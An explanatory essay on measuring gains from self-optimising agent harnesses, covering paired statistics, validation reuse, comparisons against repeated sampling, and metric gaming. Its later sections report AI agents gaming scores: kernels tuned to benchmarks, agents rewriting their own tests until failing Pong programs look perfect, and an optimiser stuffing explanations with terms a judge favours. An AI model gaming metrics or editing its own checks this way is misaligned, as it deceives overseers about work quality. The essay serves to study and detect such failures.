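A loop can greatly reduce the error in a measured gain by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose the current harness passes 62 of 89 tasks and a candidate passes 67, a gain of 5.6 points. If they had run on different sets of 89 tasks, the standard error of the gain would be 6.7 points, because one set might be easier.

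On the same tasks, only those where the results differ help to separate the two versions. Suppose the candidate fixes eight failures and breaks three tasks that used to pass. If $d$ is the share of tasks with different results and $\Delta$ is the gain, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Here that is 3.7 points. The gain is still not convincing, since a fair coin has an 11% chance of landing heads at least 8 times in 11 throws. If the candidate had fixed five tasks and broken none, the net gain would be the same, but the corresponding probability would be only 3%.

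These probabilities apply to one candidate chosen in advance. If twenty useless candidates each changed the result on 11 tasks, and their luck was independent, there would be a 91% chance that at least one fixed eight or more.

Repeated runs reduce the error from the agent's own randomness but not the error from the choice of tasks. Suppose the average pass rate is 70%, each task has its own pass probability, and these probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 points. Suppose also that the candidate's true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 89 tasks, the standard errors in points are:

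| Runs per task | Score of one version | Gain, different tasks | Gain, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Running each task five times makes a single version's score hardly more precise, because the 89 tasks might still be easier or harder than most. But it halves the error of the paired gain, because pairing has already removed most of the differences in difficulty. For the market-research agent, each run must produce a new report. Having the judge score one report five times takes less compute, but it averages out only the judge's randomness.

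### Search, validation and held-out tasks

The winner's curse applies to validation tasks too, because the loop uses them to choose between candidates. The final measure therefore needs separate held-out tasks, as in *ActiveSaddler*'s three-way split.

Splitting a small benchmark three ways leaves few tasks in each part. Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into 45 for search, 10 for validation and 34 held out. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 14.5 points for one run of 10 tasks and 7.9 points for one run of 34. If the candidates' true quality had a standard deviation of 2 points, at most about 4% of the winner's lead on the ten validation tasks would reflect a real difference in quality, even if the candidates shared half of their error variance. Choosing a candidate on ten tasks would then be close to choosing at random, although it would still rule out a harness that had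 broken completely.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more from a limited pool of evaluation tasks. After the search ends, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes tasks that the search never used. It can use half of these tasks, for example, to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and the other half to measure the result. The evaluator repeats this with many splits and averages the results. The average estimates how well this way of choosing from the shortlist performs on new tasks, which is not the same as the winning candidate's score.

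### Using up a validation set

A validation set becomes less reliable every time the loop uses it. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015), a paper on adaptive data analysis, explains why. An ordinary standard error assumes that the candidate being tested doesn't depend on earlier results from the same tasks. This is true of the first candidate. By the tenth round, the harness contains edits that were kept because they scored well on those tasks, so the assumption is false even if the optimiser has never seen the tasks themselves.

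Chance can inflate a measured gain much more in a self-optimising loop than in a single selection among fixed candidates. With $k$ candidates fixed in advance and scored on $n$ tasks, the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. When each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the worst case grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the first error by 1.7 and the second by 10. The second can grow faster because a loop can combine several edits that were each lucky on different tasks, while a single selection picks only one lucky candidate.

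Hu and Tang observed this luck accumulating. With 16 reused tasks, the current version's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 tasks, the figures were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7. The increase slows down, perhaps partly because a version with a lucky score is hard to beat. This would limit further false gains but could also block real ones.

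Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what a search learns from the reserved data. A filter compares the score on the reserved data with the score on the training data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score; otherwise, it returns the score on the reserved data with random noise added.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, also from 2015, applies a similar idea to the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 3 points and a best score of 70%, an agent loop would learn only that a candidate at 71.5% wasn't clearly better. This prevents the loop from accumulating many tiny lucky gains. But Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, so the guarantee is very loose for 89 tasks. Ladder also can't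 correct a judge that consistently favours long reports.

Using new validation tasks every round avoids the reuse, but few builders have enough of them. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for accepting edits. Each candidate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on every task where its result differs from the current version's. A success multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a failure halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. For a candidate that is no better than the current version, the bets are fair at best, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the loop stops. The candidate that fixed eight tasks and broke three would end with a stake of 3.2, so the loop would reject it unless all eight successes came first and took the stake past 20.

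ZayxShawn tried this on small Qwen models, using a loop that revised their prompts. In one experiment where no large improvement was available, keeping every edit that scored higher meant accepting 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those brought no improvement on a fresh set of problems. PACE accepted almost none. However, the 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately, so a long run can still accept some useless edits.

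Strict rules also reject good edits. In Hu and Tang's study, a conventional paired test on 16 tasks accepted only three edits in 16 runs on question classification. Those runs ended 7.4 points below runs that kept whichever version scored higher with one model, and 12.3 points below with the other. Over whole runs, no acceptance rule in the main study did better than keeping the higher-scoring version. Builders may therefore do better to accept some edits that score higher by chance, provided they measure the reported gain on tasks that weren't used to choose the edits.

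### What a small holdout can show

Wahi reports results for one suite of 100 contract cases, with 81 used for training and 19 held out. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. He thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and says this is the only result in his work for which he would defend a claim that the improvement generalises.

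Wahi's gains amount to nine of 81 cases, and two of 19 on the held-out set. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the results by up to one case, so the held-out gain is only one case larger than ordinary variation. If the new version fixed two held-out cases and broke none, the standard error of that gain is about 7 points. The two gains are close as percentages, but this is weak evidence because a score on 19 cases can change only in steps of 5.3 points. The held-out result is consistent with a real improvement of about 10 points, but on its own it is also consistent with no improvement.

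Wahi's other holdouts contain only four to eight cases, so one case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. He treats these results as a "smoke alarm" for gross failures and uses no holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases. The check flags an edit if the training score rises but the held-out score does not. On a holdout of five cases, a real improvement of 10 points would usually fix one case or none, so the check would often flag a good edit.

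### Choosing the number of tasks and runs

The builder should settle these numbers before the loop starts, because a person who has seen a promising result will be tempted to stop there. For the market-research agent, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose the smallest gain worth having, $\delta$. Suppose it is 0.05 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1.

2. Run a pilot on about twenty briefs. Run the current version twice, to see how much the score moves when nothing has changed, and run a few trial edits. For each trial edit, calculate the variance $v$ of the difference between its score and the current version's on the same brief. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, $v$ is 0.0225.

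3. Calculate the number of held-out tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, this is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8v}{\delta^2}$$

   which gives 72 briefs. Pass-or-fail results need more. With the assumptions behind the table of standard errors, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 590 tasks with one run each, or about 140 tasks with five runs each. Repeated runs therefore make sense when new tasks are hard to find.

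4. Calculate the number of tasks for choosing between candidates. If $u$ is half the variance of the difference between two candidates' scores on the same brief, half of the winner's lead is real when

$$n = \frac{u}{\sigma_q^2}$$

With $u = 0.011$ and a standard deviation of 0.02 for true quality, this takes 28 briefs. If the edits are so small that the standard deviation is only 0.01, it takes about 110. We can roughly estimate $\sigma_q^2$ from the pilot by dividing $u$ by the number of pilot briefs and subtracting the result from the variance of the trial edits' average scores.

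5. Check the cost. Sixty candidates on 28 briefs make 1,680 reports, and scoring the first and last versions on 72 held-out briefs adds 144. Evaluation is likely to dominate the budget: in the one run for which Wahi recorded the cost in full, proposing and reviewing the edits took about 15,000 tokens and running the tests took about 45 million. If the total is too high, the builder can try fewer candidates or accept that the experiment will detect only larger gains.

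6. Write down the numbers, the stopping rule and the planned comparison. When the loop has finished, score the original and final versions on the held-out tasks, once.

Even a small final check is worth its cost. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection tasks, the reported gain was typically wrong by 15.5 points. Scoring the original and current versions on 64 new tasks reduced the typical error to 5.7 points and cost a tenth as much as the search. That error is still about as large as the average gain in those loops, so a builder needs several hundred such tasks to confirm a gain of a few points.

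## Do the gains hold on new tasks and against simpler methods?

Even if a revised harness scores better than the old one on held-out tasks, the money spent revising it might have improved the output more if spent another way. Instead of testing sixty versions of the market-research agent, a company could keep the original harness, have it write five reports for each brief and send the client the best one. Researchers call this test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each task, through repeated attempts or revision, without changing the harness. A fair test of a self-optimising system therefore needs held-out tasks and a matched budget, meaning that every method gets the same computation and feedback.

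What counts as a matched budget depends on how often the company will use the result. If a report costs $c$ to produce, five attempts per brief cost $5c$. An evolved harness costs $c$ per brief plus a share of the search cost $S$, spread over $N$ briefs. The two cost the same when

$$5c = c + \frac{S}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{S}{4c}$$

The search planned in the previous section needed 1,680 reports, which puts the break-even point at 420 briefs. Below that number, repeated attempts are cheaper. Above it, the evolved harness is cheaper, but it still has to be as good. (This leaves out the cost of judging the reports and writing the edits.)

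### Five attempts or five revisions?

Wang and colleagues made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the set of 89 command-line tasks. They gave each method five runs per task and started all of them from the same minimal harness, a model with one tool for running commands. The methods were:

- Parallel sampling: five independent attempts at each task, from which the method picks one.
- Sequential refinement: five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
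- Harness evolution: five rounds on all the tasks, with one shared harness that the optimiser rewrites between rounds.
- Task-specific evolution, which the paper calls harness scaling: the same, but with a separate harness for each task.

For harness evolution they used an existing optimiser, Agentic Harness Engineering, and switched off the part that fetches ready-made harnesses from outside. They ran everything twice with each of three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In each case the same model did the tasks and edited the harness. The average percentages of tasks solved were:

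| Method | No tests available | Tests available | Tests available, any of five runs counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Task-specific evolution | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The first column is closest to market research because the model had to judge its own work. Harness evolution did no better than leaving the harness alone, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. Parallel sampling helped all three models, even though each had to choose among its own five attempts.

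The second column makes harness evolution look worse than it is. With parallel sampling, the tests pick out a successful attempt if there is one, so 82.0% is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solved. The 69.7% for harness evolution is the success rate of single attempts. The third column credits both methods with any success in five runs, and the gap shrinks to 3 points, which could be chance. More importantly, the edits don't seem to have made new tasks solvable. If they had, five successive versions of the harness should together have solved more tasks than five attempts with the original, but they solved slightly fewer.

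The table also shows that the gain depends on how the best attempt is chosen. Choosing with tests gained 14.4 points over a single attempt, while letting the model choose gained 4.1. A company that orders five market reports per brief has no test that identifies the best one, so the smaller gain is the relevant one.

To find out whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 45 search, 10 validation and 34 held-out tasks described earlier. The average on the held-out tasks stayed at 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

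They read this as a sign of severe overfitting, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Overfitting means that a gain on the search tasks fails to carry over to new ones, but in their main experiment harness evolution gained only 2.1 points on the search tasks themselves, so there was little gain to lose. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table of standard errors, the held-out result, from 34 tasks with six runs each, also has a standard error of about 3 points, so a true gain of 5 points remains possible.

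The search was also short, at five rounds, whereas Lee and colleagues typically try about 60 harnesses. Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6. With the doubled budget, the evolved harness had a held-out score of 63.0%, compared with 63.3% for the initial harness.

The edits were sensible. The optimiser told the agent to produce its output file early, copy fragile data before changing it and recheck the task's constraints before finishing. When written advice stopped helping, the optimiser added code that counted turns and blocked the agent from finishing without the required files. Many task-specific edits only recorded the solution to one problem, such as the right installation order for a particular program. A competent agent can often rediscover such facts within a single run, so recording them saves time on tasks it could already solve.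 Wang and colleagues suspect that the remaining failures came mostly from the model's reasoning, which editing the harness would not fix.

### A new harness for every game

The same study found large gains in a different setting, ARC-AGI-3, which is a collection of puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for a level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared and capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25.

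Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a strong harness designed by people, with its memory switched off. They compared a fixed version with an evolving one, in which the agent could write notes, instructions and tools for itself while it played. Both versions had 2,000 actions per game. Over 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with the evolving one, which scored higher on 19 games and lower on 4. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1 with the fixed harness and 38.2 with the evolving one, which scored higher on 18 games and lower on 6.

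Notes alone produced smaller gains, to 59.3 and 25.9. One game, in which the player has to match symbols that may be rotated or mirrored, shows why tools added so much. With only notes, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, tried combinations one after another and was still on the second level after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

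On EdgeBench, where the agent writes a program that plays a longer strategy or adventure game, the gains were smaller. Each method had 12 hours per game, including time spent editing the harness. The average over five games rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's scores fell slightly on two of the five. These figures are averages of two runs, using the best score reached at any point in each run.

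None of this shows that a loop can produce a reusable harness, and Wang and colleagues say that reuse was not the aim. The agent revised its harness on the same game that produced the score, and nobody tested the revised harness on a different game. A tool for reading the second level of one puzzle is useless elsewhere. The equivalent in market research would be a script that the agent writes to read one country's trade statistics for one brief. Such a script may be well worth having, but as part of the work on that brief.

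The budgets on ARC-AGI-3 were also equal only in game actions. Writing and running tools didn't count as actions, and the agents ran their own tools an average of 132 and 197 times per game. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation that the scoring doesn't count.

### Gains that carried over

Other studies did find improvements on new tasks. Lee and colleagues used three datasets to evolve a harness for sorting texts into categories, then tested it on nine datasets not used in the search. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE (the best harness designed by people) and 69.6% for a prompt with 32 worked examples. Its lead over ACE was 2.9 points, down from 7.7 points on new texts from the three original datasets.

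In their experiment on olympiad mathematics, the evolved harness looked up similar solved problems before answering. It raised average accuracy from 34.1% to 38.8% on 200 new problems and five models, four of which had not been used to evolve it. Ordinary keyword search over the same collection reached 37.5%, and a standard method that searches by meaning reached 38.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking up solved problems at all, and the evolved way of doing it added 0.7 to 1.3 points.

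On text classification, Lee and colleagues did match the number of candidates each optimiser could evaluate. One control, called best-of-N, wrote each candidate without learning from earlier ones. Its best candidate reached 44.2% on the search tasks, compared with 56.7% for the best candidate from their own optimiser. This is good evidence that their search learned from its failures. It doesn't answer Wang and colleagues' question, because the control made repeated attempts at writing the harness, not at each classification.

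*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a reusable gain. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research. The agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate model, and edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed sum. The agent sees a public score while it works, and its finished solution then gets a private score on data it never saw. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the search tasks. The optimiser, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposes a rewrite of the agent's code, and the loop keeps the rewrite if it raises the grade.

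In eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four. Although the grade is private from the agent, the loop uses it to choose between candidates, so it is a fitness signal and some of the rise will be luck. The final measure was a set of four external benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues compared the agent at the start, the final agent, and a third agent that people had developed over two years:

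| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: 10 programming-contest problems | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: 22 machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: 18 research tasks | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: one forecasting task | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

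The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which seem to reflect mainly the variation between repeated runs rather than the choice of tasks. The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks. On the weather task, it found the same kind of improvement in all three runs, while each of the other two agents found something comparable in at most one. Weather forecasting was the benchmark least like the search tasks, but one task can't show much about how the agent would do in other unfamiliar fields.

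The final agent's results against the human-engineered agent are less impressive. The two are within ordinary error of each other on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The final agent won easily on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent was a weak opponent there, doing no better than the stripped-down version from which the loop had started. All the researchers work for Weco AI, which develops the human-engineered agent and uses it in production, so they had a stake in both sides of the comparison, and no outside group chose the opponent. They did test that opponent against six independent agents on FML-Bench, where it came first by a small margin, but they left out the agent that the benchmark's creators had introduced.

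This study partly meets the demand for a matched budget. The starting agent already works by repeated attempts and revision, and on each benchmark every agent had the same limit on money or steps, such as $5 per run on ALE-Bench. The loop therefore improved how an agent uses its test-time computation, whereas Wang and colleagues had treated such loops and test-time computation as alternatives. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the eight-day search, and Srikanth and colleagues didn't test whether running the starting agent several times and keeping the best result would have done as well for the same total cost.

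### Less metric gaming, as a side effect

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the evolved agents had become better at raising scores without improving what the scores measure. They used KernelBench, in which an agent has to write faster versions of kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip. The loop had never used tasks of this kind.

The agent optimised each kernel for its speed when run alone. The researchers then measured the kernel's speed inside a program that trains a real model. They counted a case as gaming if the kernel alone was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original and either less than half of the speed-up remained in training or the kernel crashed. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program and averaged the speeds over three runs.

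The starting agent gamed 21 of the 38 combinations (55%), the agent from step 47 gamed 15 (39%), and the final agent gamed 12 (32%). The human-engineered agent also gamed 15 (39%). The final agent gamed only three fewer than the human-engineered agent, a difference that could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing, though some of the combinations probably share a kernel and so aren't independent.

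The definition of gaming has two weaknesses. It includes kernels that crash in training, which may just be fragile, so the count includes ordinary mistakes as well as exploitation of the test. It also treats a kernel with no speed-up as honest, so an agent that never made anything faster would have a gaming rate of 0%. This makes the rates hard to interpret without knowing how many kernels each agent sped up.

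Srikanth and colleagues call the fall in gaming emergent because the loop never measured gaming. But the loop did reward solutions whose gains held up on hidden data, which makes the fall less surprising. The final agent's code also adds a sentence to every request for a program, reminding the model that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer general solutions. That reminder could reduce gaming on its own, but the researchers can't say which rewrites were responsible for the fall.

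Another change affected the grading. On one search task, a single failed test crashed the whole scoring script, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch looks like a legitimate fix, but the old and new agents were not scored in quite the same way on that task, so part of the rise in the private grade may come from the patch. The patch does not affect the external benchmarks.

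### How weak was the starting point?

A large gain is easier to get from a poor harness, and several of these studies began with one. The starting agent in AIDE² put the full history of its earlier attempts into each request, so its requests grew until some were too long for the model, which ended five of its runs on FML-Bench. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made its requests about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. That is a real improvement, but an engineer would probably have found it too, since the human-engineered agent's requests were already much smaller than the starting agent's.

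*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures needed to judge the size of such gains. It tested five models, each with two different coding tools, on optimising simple harnesses for four kinds of task. The optimiser could study detailed results on a fifth of the tasks but saw only average scores on another two-fifths. A separate server withheld the remaining two-fifths until the optimiser had named its final candidate. Each optimiser could run the agent through each of the first two sets up to four times.

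The researchers, all at the company Scale AI, also ran five existing harnesses on the same held-out tasks with the same models. They report gains as a share of the possible improvement, and converting these back into ordinary scores gives:

| Task | Starting harness | Average optimised harness | Best optimised harness | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA: questions about office documents | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
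| BrowseComp-Plus: research in a fixed collection | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: command-line tasks | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GAIA: questions for a general assistant | 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The gains on held-out tasks are real, and some are large. But on every task, the average optimised harness did worse than an existing harness that anyone could have installed without a search. The best of the ten optimiser setups scored about 2 points higher than the best existing harness on two tasks, 2 points lower on a third, and 15 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Picking the best of ten after seeing the results slightly overstates how well the optimisers did, and picking the best of five also overstates how well the existing harnesses did.

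A builder whose market-research agent is a quick prototype should therefore try an established research harness before running an optimisation search. If a week of optimisation raises the prototype's score from 0.34 to 0.62, the gain is real, but an established harness might already have scored that high without the extra work.

### Why the results differ

Room to improve explains much of the variation in gains. The harness in Wang and colleagues' main experiment already solved about 68% of its tasks, while most systems that improved elsewhere started lower. The pattern also appears within AIDE². The evolved agent improved results with Gemini 3 Flash, the model used in the search, but with the much stronger Fable 5 its result on MLE-Bench was within one standard error of the starting agent's.

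Optimising the harness helps a low-scoring agent only if the harness is what holds the agent back. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, divided a harness's instructions into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking itself and changing course. They optimised each part separately for a small open model. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, revising only the rules for checking and changing course raised success on 134 held-out tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%. Revising any one of the other three parts added 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points, and none of these gains was distinguishable from chance.

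The useful rules were simple, such as not repeating an action that had no effect and opening a closed cupboard before reaching into it. They worked because the agent made the same mistakes in many tasks and a sentence could describe the remedy. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the optimiser found no edit worth keeping in any part, even though the average score of about 0.54 left plenty of room for improvement. The agent apparently had no recurring fault there that general advice could fix.

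The 76.1% score is probably too high. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of the four parts using the same tasks on which they reported its gain, and a second run with twice the budget reached 72.4%. Their scores also vary by chance. When they split a budget of 64 runs among the four parts, each part had too few runs for the optimiser to accept any edit, so the final harness was identical to the original. It scored 65.7% and the original scored 64.2%, a difference of 1.5 points due to chance.

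That failure may mean that some searches find nothing because they are too short. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites, compared with five rounds in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But AIDE² found its first two improvements at steps 2 and 6, and Wang and colleagues saw no gain from doubling the rounds, so length can't be the only reason.

The strength of the optimiser may matter as much. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive GPT releases as optimisers on OfficeQA, with everything else unchanged, and the share of the possible improvement they achieved rose from 3% to 49%. AIDE² used a strong model to rewrite the harness of a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues had each of three models edit its own harness, and only the weakest, GPT-5.4 mini, scored worse on the held-out tasks afterwards.

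The evidence on detailed feedback is mixed. The games that produced large gains give continual feedback on progress, while a command-line task gives only a pass or a failure. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, harness evolution produced a loss of 0.8 points without tests and a gain of 2.1 with them, which also suggests that detailed feedback helps, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. Lee and colleagues found raw traces far more useful than summaries. In HarnessOpt-Bench, however, optimisers that spent more of their effort reading evaluation output tended to achieve less, and only 7 of 111 runs requested detailed traces. This is only a correlation, and optimisers may read more when they are stuck. Trying changes in more parts of the harness was associated with larger gains on all four tasks.

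A varied set of search tasks should discourage edits that help with only one kind of task, since they raise the average score very little. AIDE² used three kinds of AI research work, Lee and colleagues used datasets on law, medicine and chemistry, and both found gains that carried over to new tasks. But Terminal-Bench is also varied, and none of these studies compared a varied set with a uniform one while keeping everything else the same.

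Private selection scores have more direct support. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that used that score could have accepted them. Still, Wang and colleagues also chose their harness on tasks that the optimiser hadn't worked on, and found no gain. Hidden scores can stop a loop from keeping bad edits, but they don't help the optimiser produce good ones. They also don't catch shortcuts that work equally well on hidden tasks.

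The studies differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes. Starting AIDE² from the human-engineered agent would be a useful experiment. Srikanth and colleagues report only runs that began with the stripped-down agent or one of its descendants, so their results don't show whether the loop can improve a harness that people have already refined.

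The builder of the market-research agent can answer this question for one system, even if the general question stays open. The builder could compare four setups on new briefs, namely the current harness, the evolved harness, an established research harness, and the current harness with five attempts per brief and a judge to choose among them. Assessors should rate the reports without knowing which setup produced them, and the judge that chose among the five attempts shouldn't be an assessor. If the evolved harness beats the current one but doesn't beat the established harness or the five attempts, the search has found a real improvement, but the company could have had it for less money.

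## How does optimisation game a metric?

Metric gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a score rises without any improvement in what it should measure. If every comparison uses the same faulty score, a revised harness can score higher on new briefs and beat its rivals on a matched budget while writing worse reports. Testing on more briefs averages out random errors but not a judge's bias towards long lists of markets, and a loop that searches for higher scores will tend to find such a bias.

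### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control the outcome. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This version dates from 1997, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Strathern.

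*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a metric can fail under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for error in the metric. When that error is random, this is the winner's curse. The other three effects are systematic, so testing on more briefs doesn't remove them.

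In extremal Goodhart, the search pushes outputs into a range where the link between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose a report on $m$ markets is worth $0.2m - 0.02m^2$ to a client, because each extra market adds something new but leaves less room for the others. Reports on one, two and three markets are worth 0.18, 0.32 and 0.42. A builder who has seen only these reports may conclude that each extra market adds about 0.12. A judge that follows this rule scores a report on seven markets at 0.90, although it is worth 0.42, the same as the report on three. It scores a report on ten markets at 1.26, although that report is worth nothing.

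The builder's rule was too simple here, but the relationship between the metric and output quality can also change. For example, the agent might open web pages for each of the first five markets, then run out of searches and write about the rest from memory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

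Causal Goodhart can happen at ordinary scores. Careful research leads analysts to cite more sources and reach sounder conclusions, so the number of sources is a fair guide to quality as long as nobody targets it. If the optimiser tells the agent to cite at least thirty sources, the agent can add links without doing any more research. The count then no longer indicates quality, even though thirty may be a normal number for a good report.

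Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a goal of its own. A company that sells market data might write web pages for research agents to find and cite. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", after a story from colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. The builder of a loop takes a similar risk by rewarding the optimiser for the judge's score. Without any intention to cheat, the optimiser can change features that never varied when the builder checked the judge, such as the wording of section headings.

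### When the true score starts to fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far such a search can go before it does harm. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Collecting enough human choices would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to make the choices instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

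The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model's weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. The amount of optimisation is the distance $d$ between the new distribution of answers and the original one, defined as the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, that divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score followed

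$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial rate of gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gain wears off. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score peaks. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces $d$ inside the bracket.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

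Best-of-$n$ is a mild form of optimisation because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. Picking the best of five answers gives a distance of 0.90, and picking the best of 60 gives 1.76. If the gold score peaked at 60 answers, it would take about 690,000 to lose the whole gain. A company that has a judge choose among five market reports is therefore probably at less risk than one that runs a long search in which each edit builds on the last.

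The fall in the gold score also rules out the simplest kind of random error as an explanation. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula that Hu and Tang use for the winner's curse. Under that formula, true quality always rises with the score on average, though by less than the score suggests, so this kind of error can make a gain smaller than expected but can't turn it into a loss.

The gold model was itself a larger reward model, so the experiment shows the proxy diverging from that model, not from people's judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth.

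Later studies of agents that revise themselves have mostly compared the loop's own score with a hidden one. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and Zhao (2026) tested updates to game-playing agents in two simplified forms of poker and a simulation with several players. In 51 of 90 cases, the updates that the proxy rated best included none of those that were actually best. The loop could still have chosen an improvement in those cases, but not the largest one available.

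In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its program and the tests that scored it. In Pong, six of seven models finished with −21, the worst possible result, while their own tests gave the programs between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1. A random player averages −20.7, so these programs had never learned to play. Making tests easier was probably not the main problem, because real scores in Breakout fell for four of six models when Guo and colleagues allowed only changes that strengthened the tests.

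### Three failures in production

Wahi saw optimisers raise faulty scores in several of his working loops. One judge compared the agent's reasons for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's, and it gave a lot of weight to particular terms. It failed a correct explanation of why a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement because the explanation left out a standard phrase. The optimiser exploited this preference by telling the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

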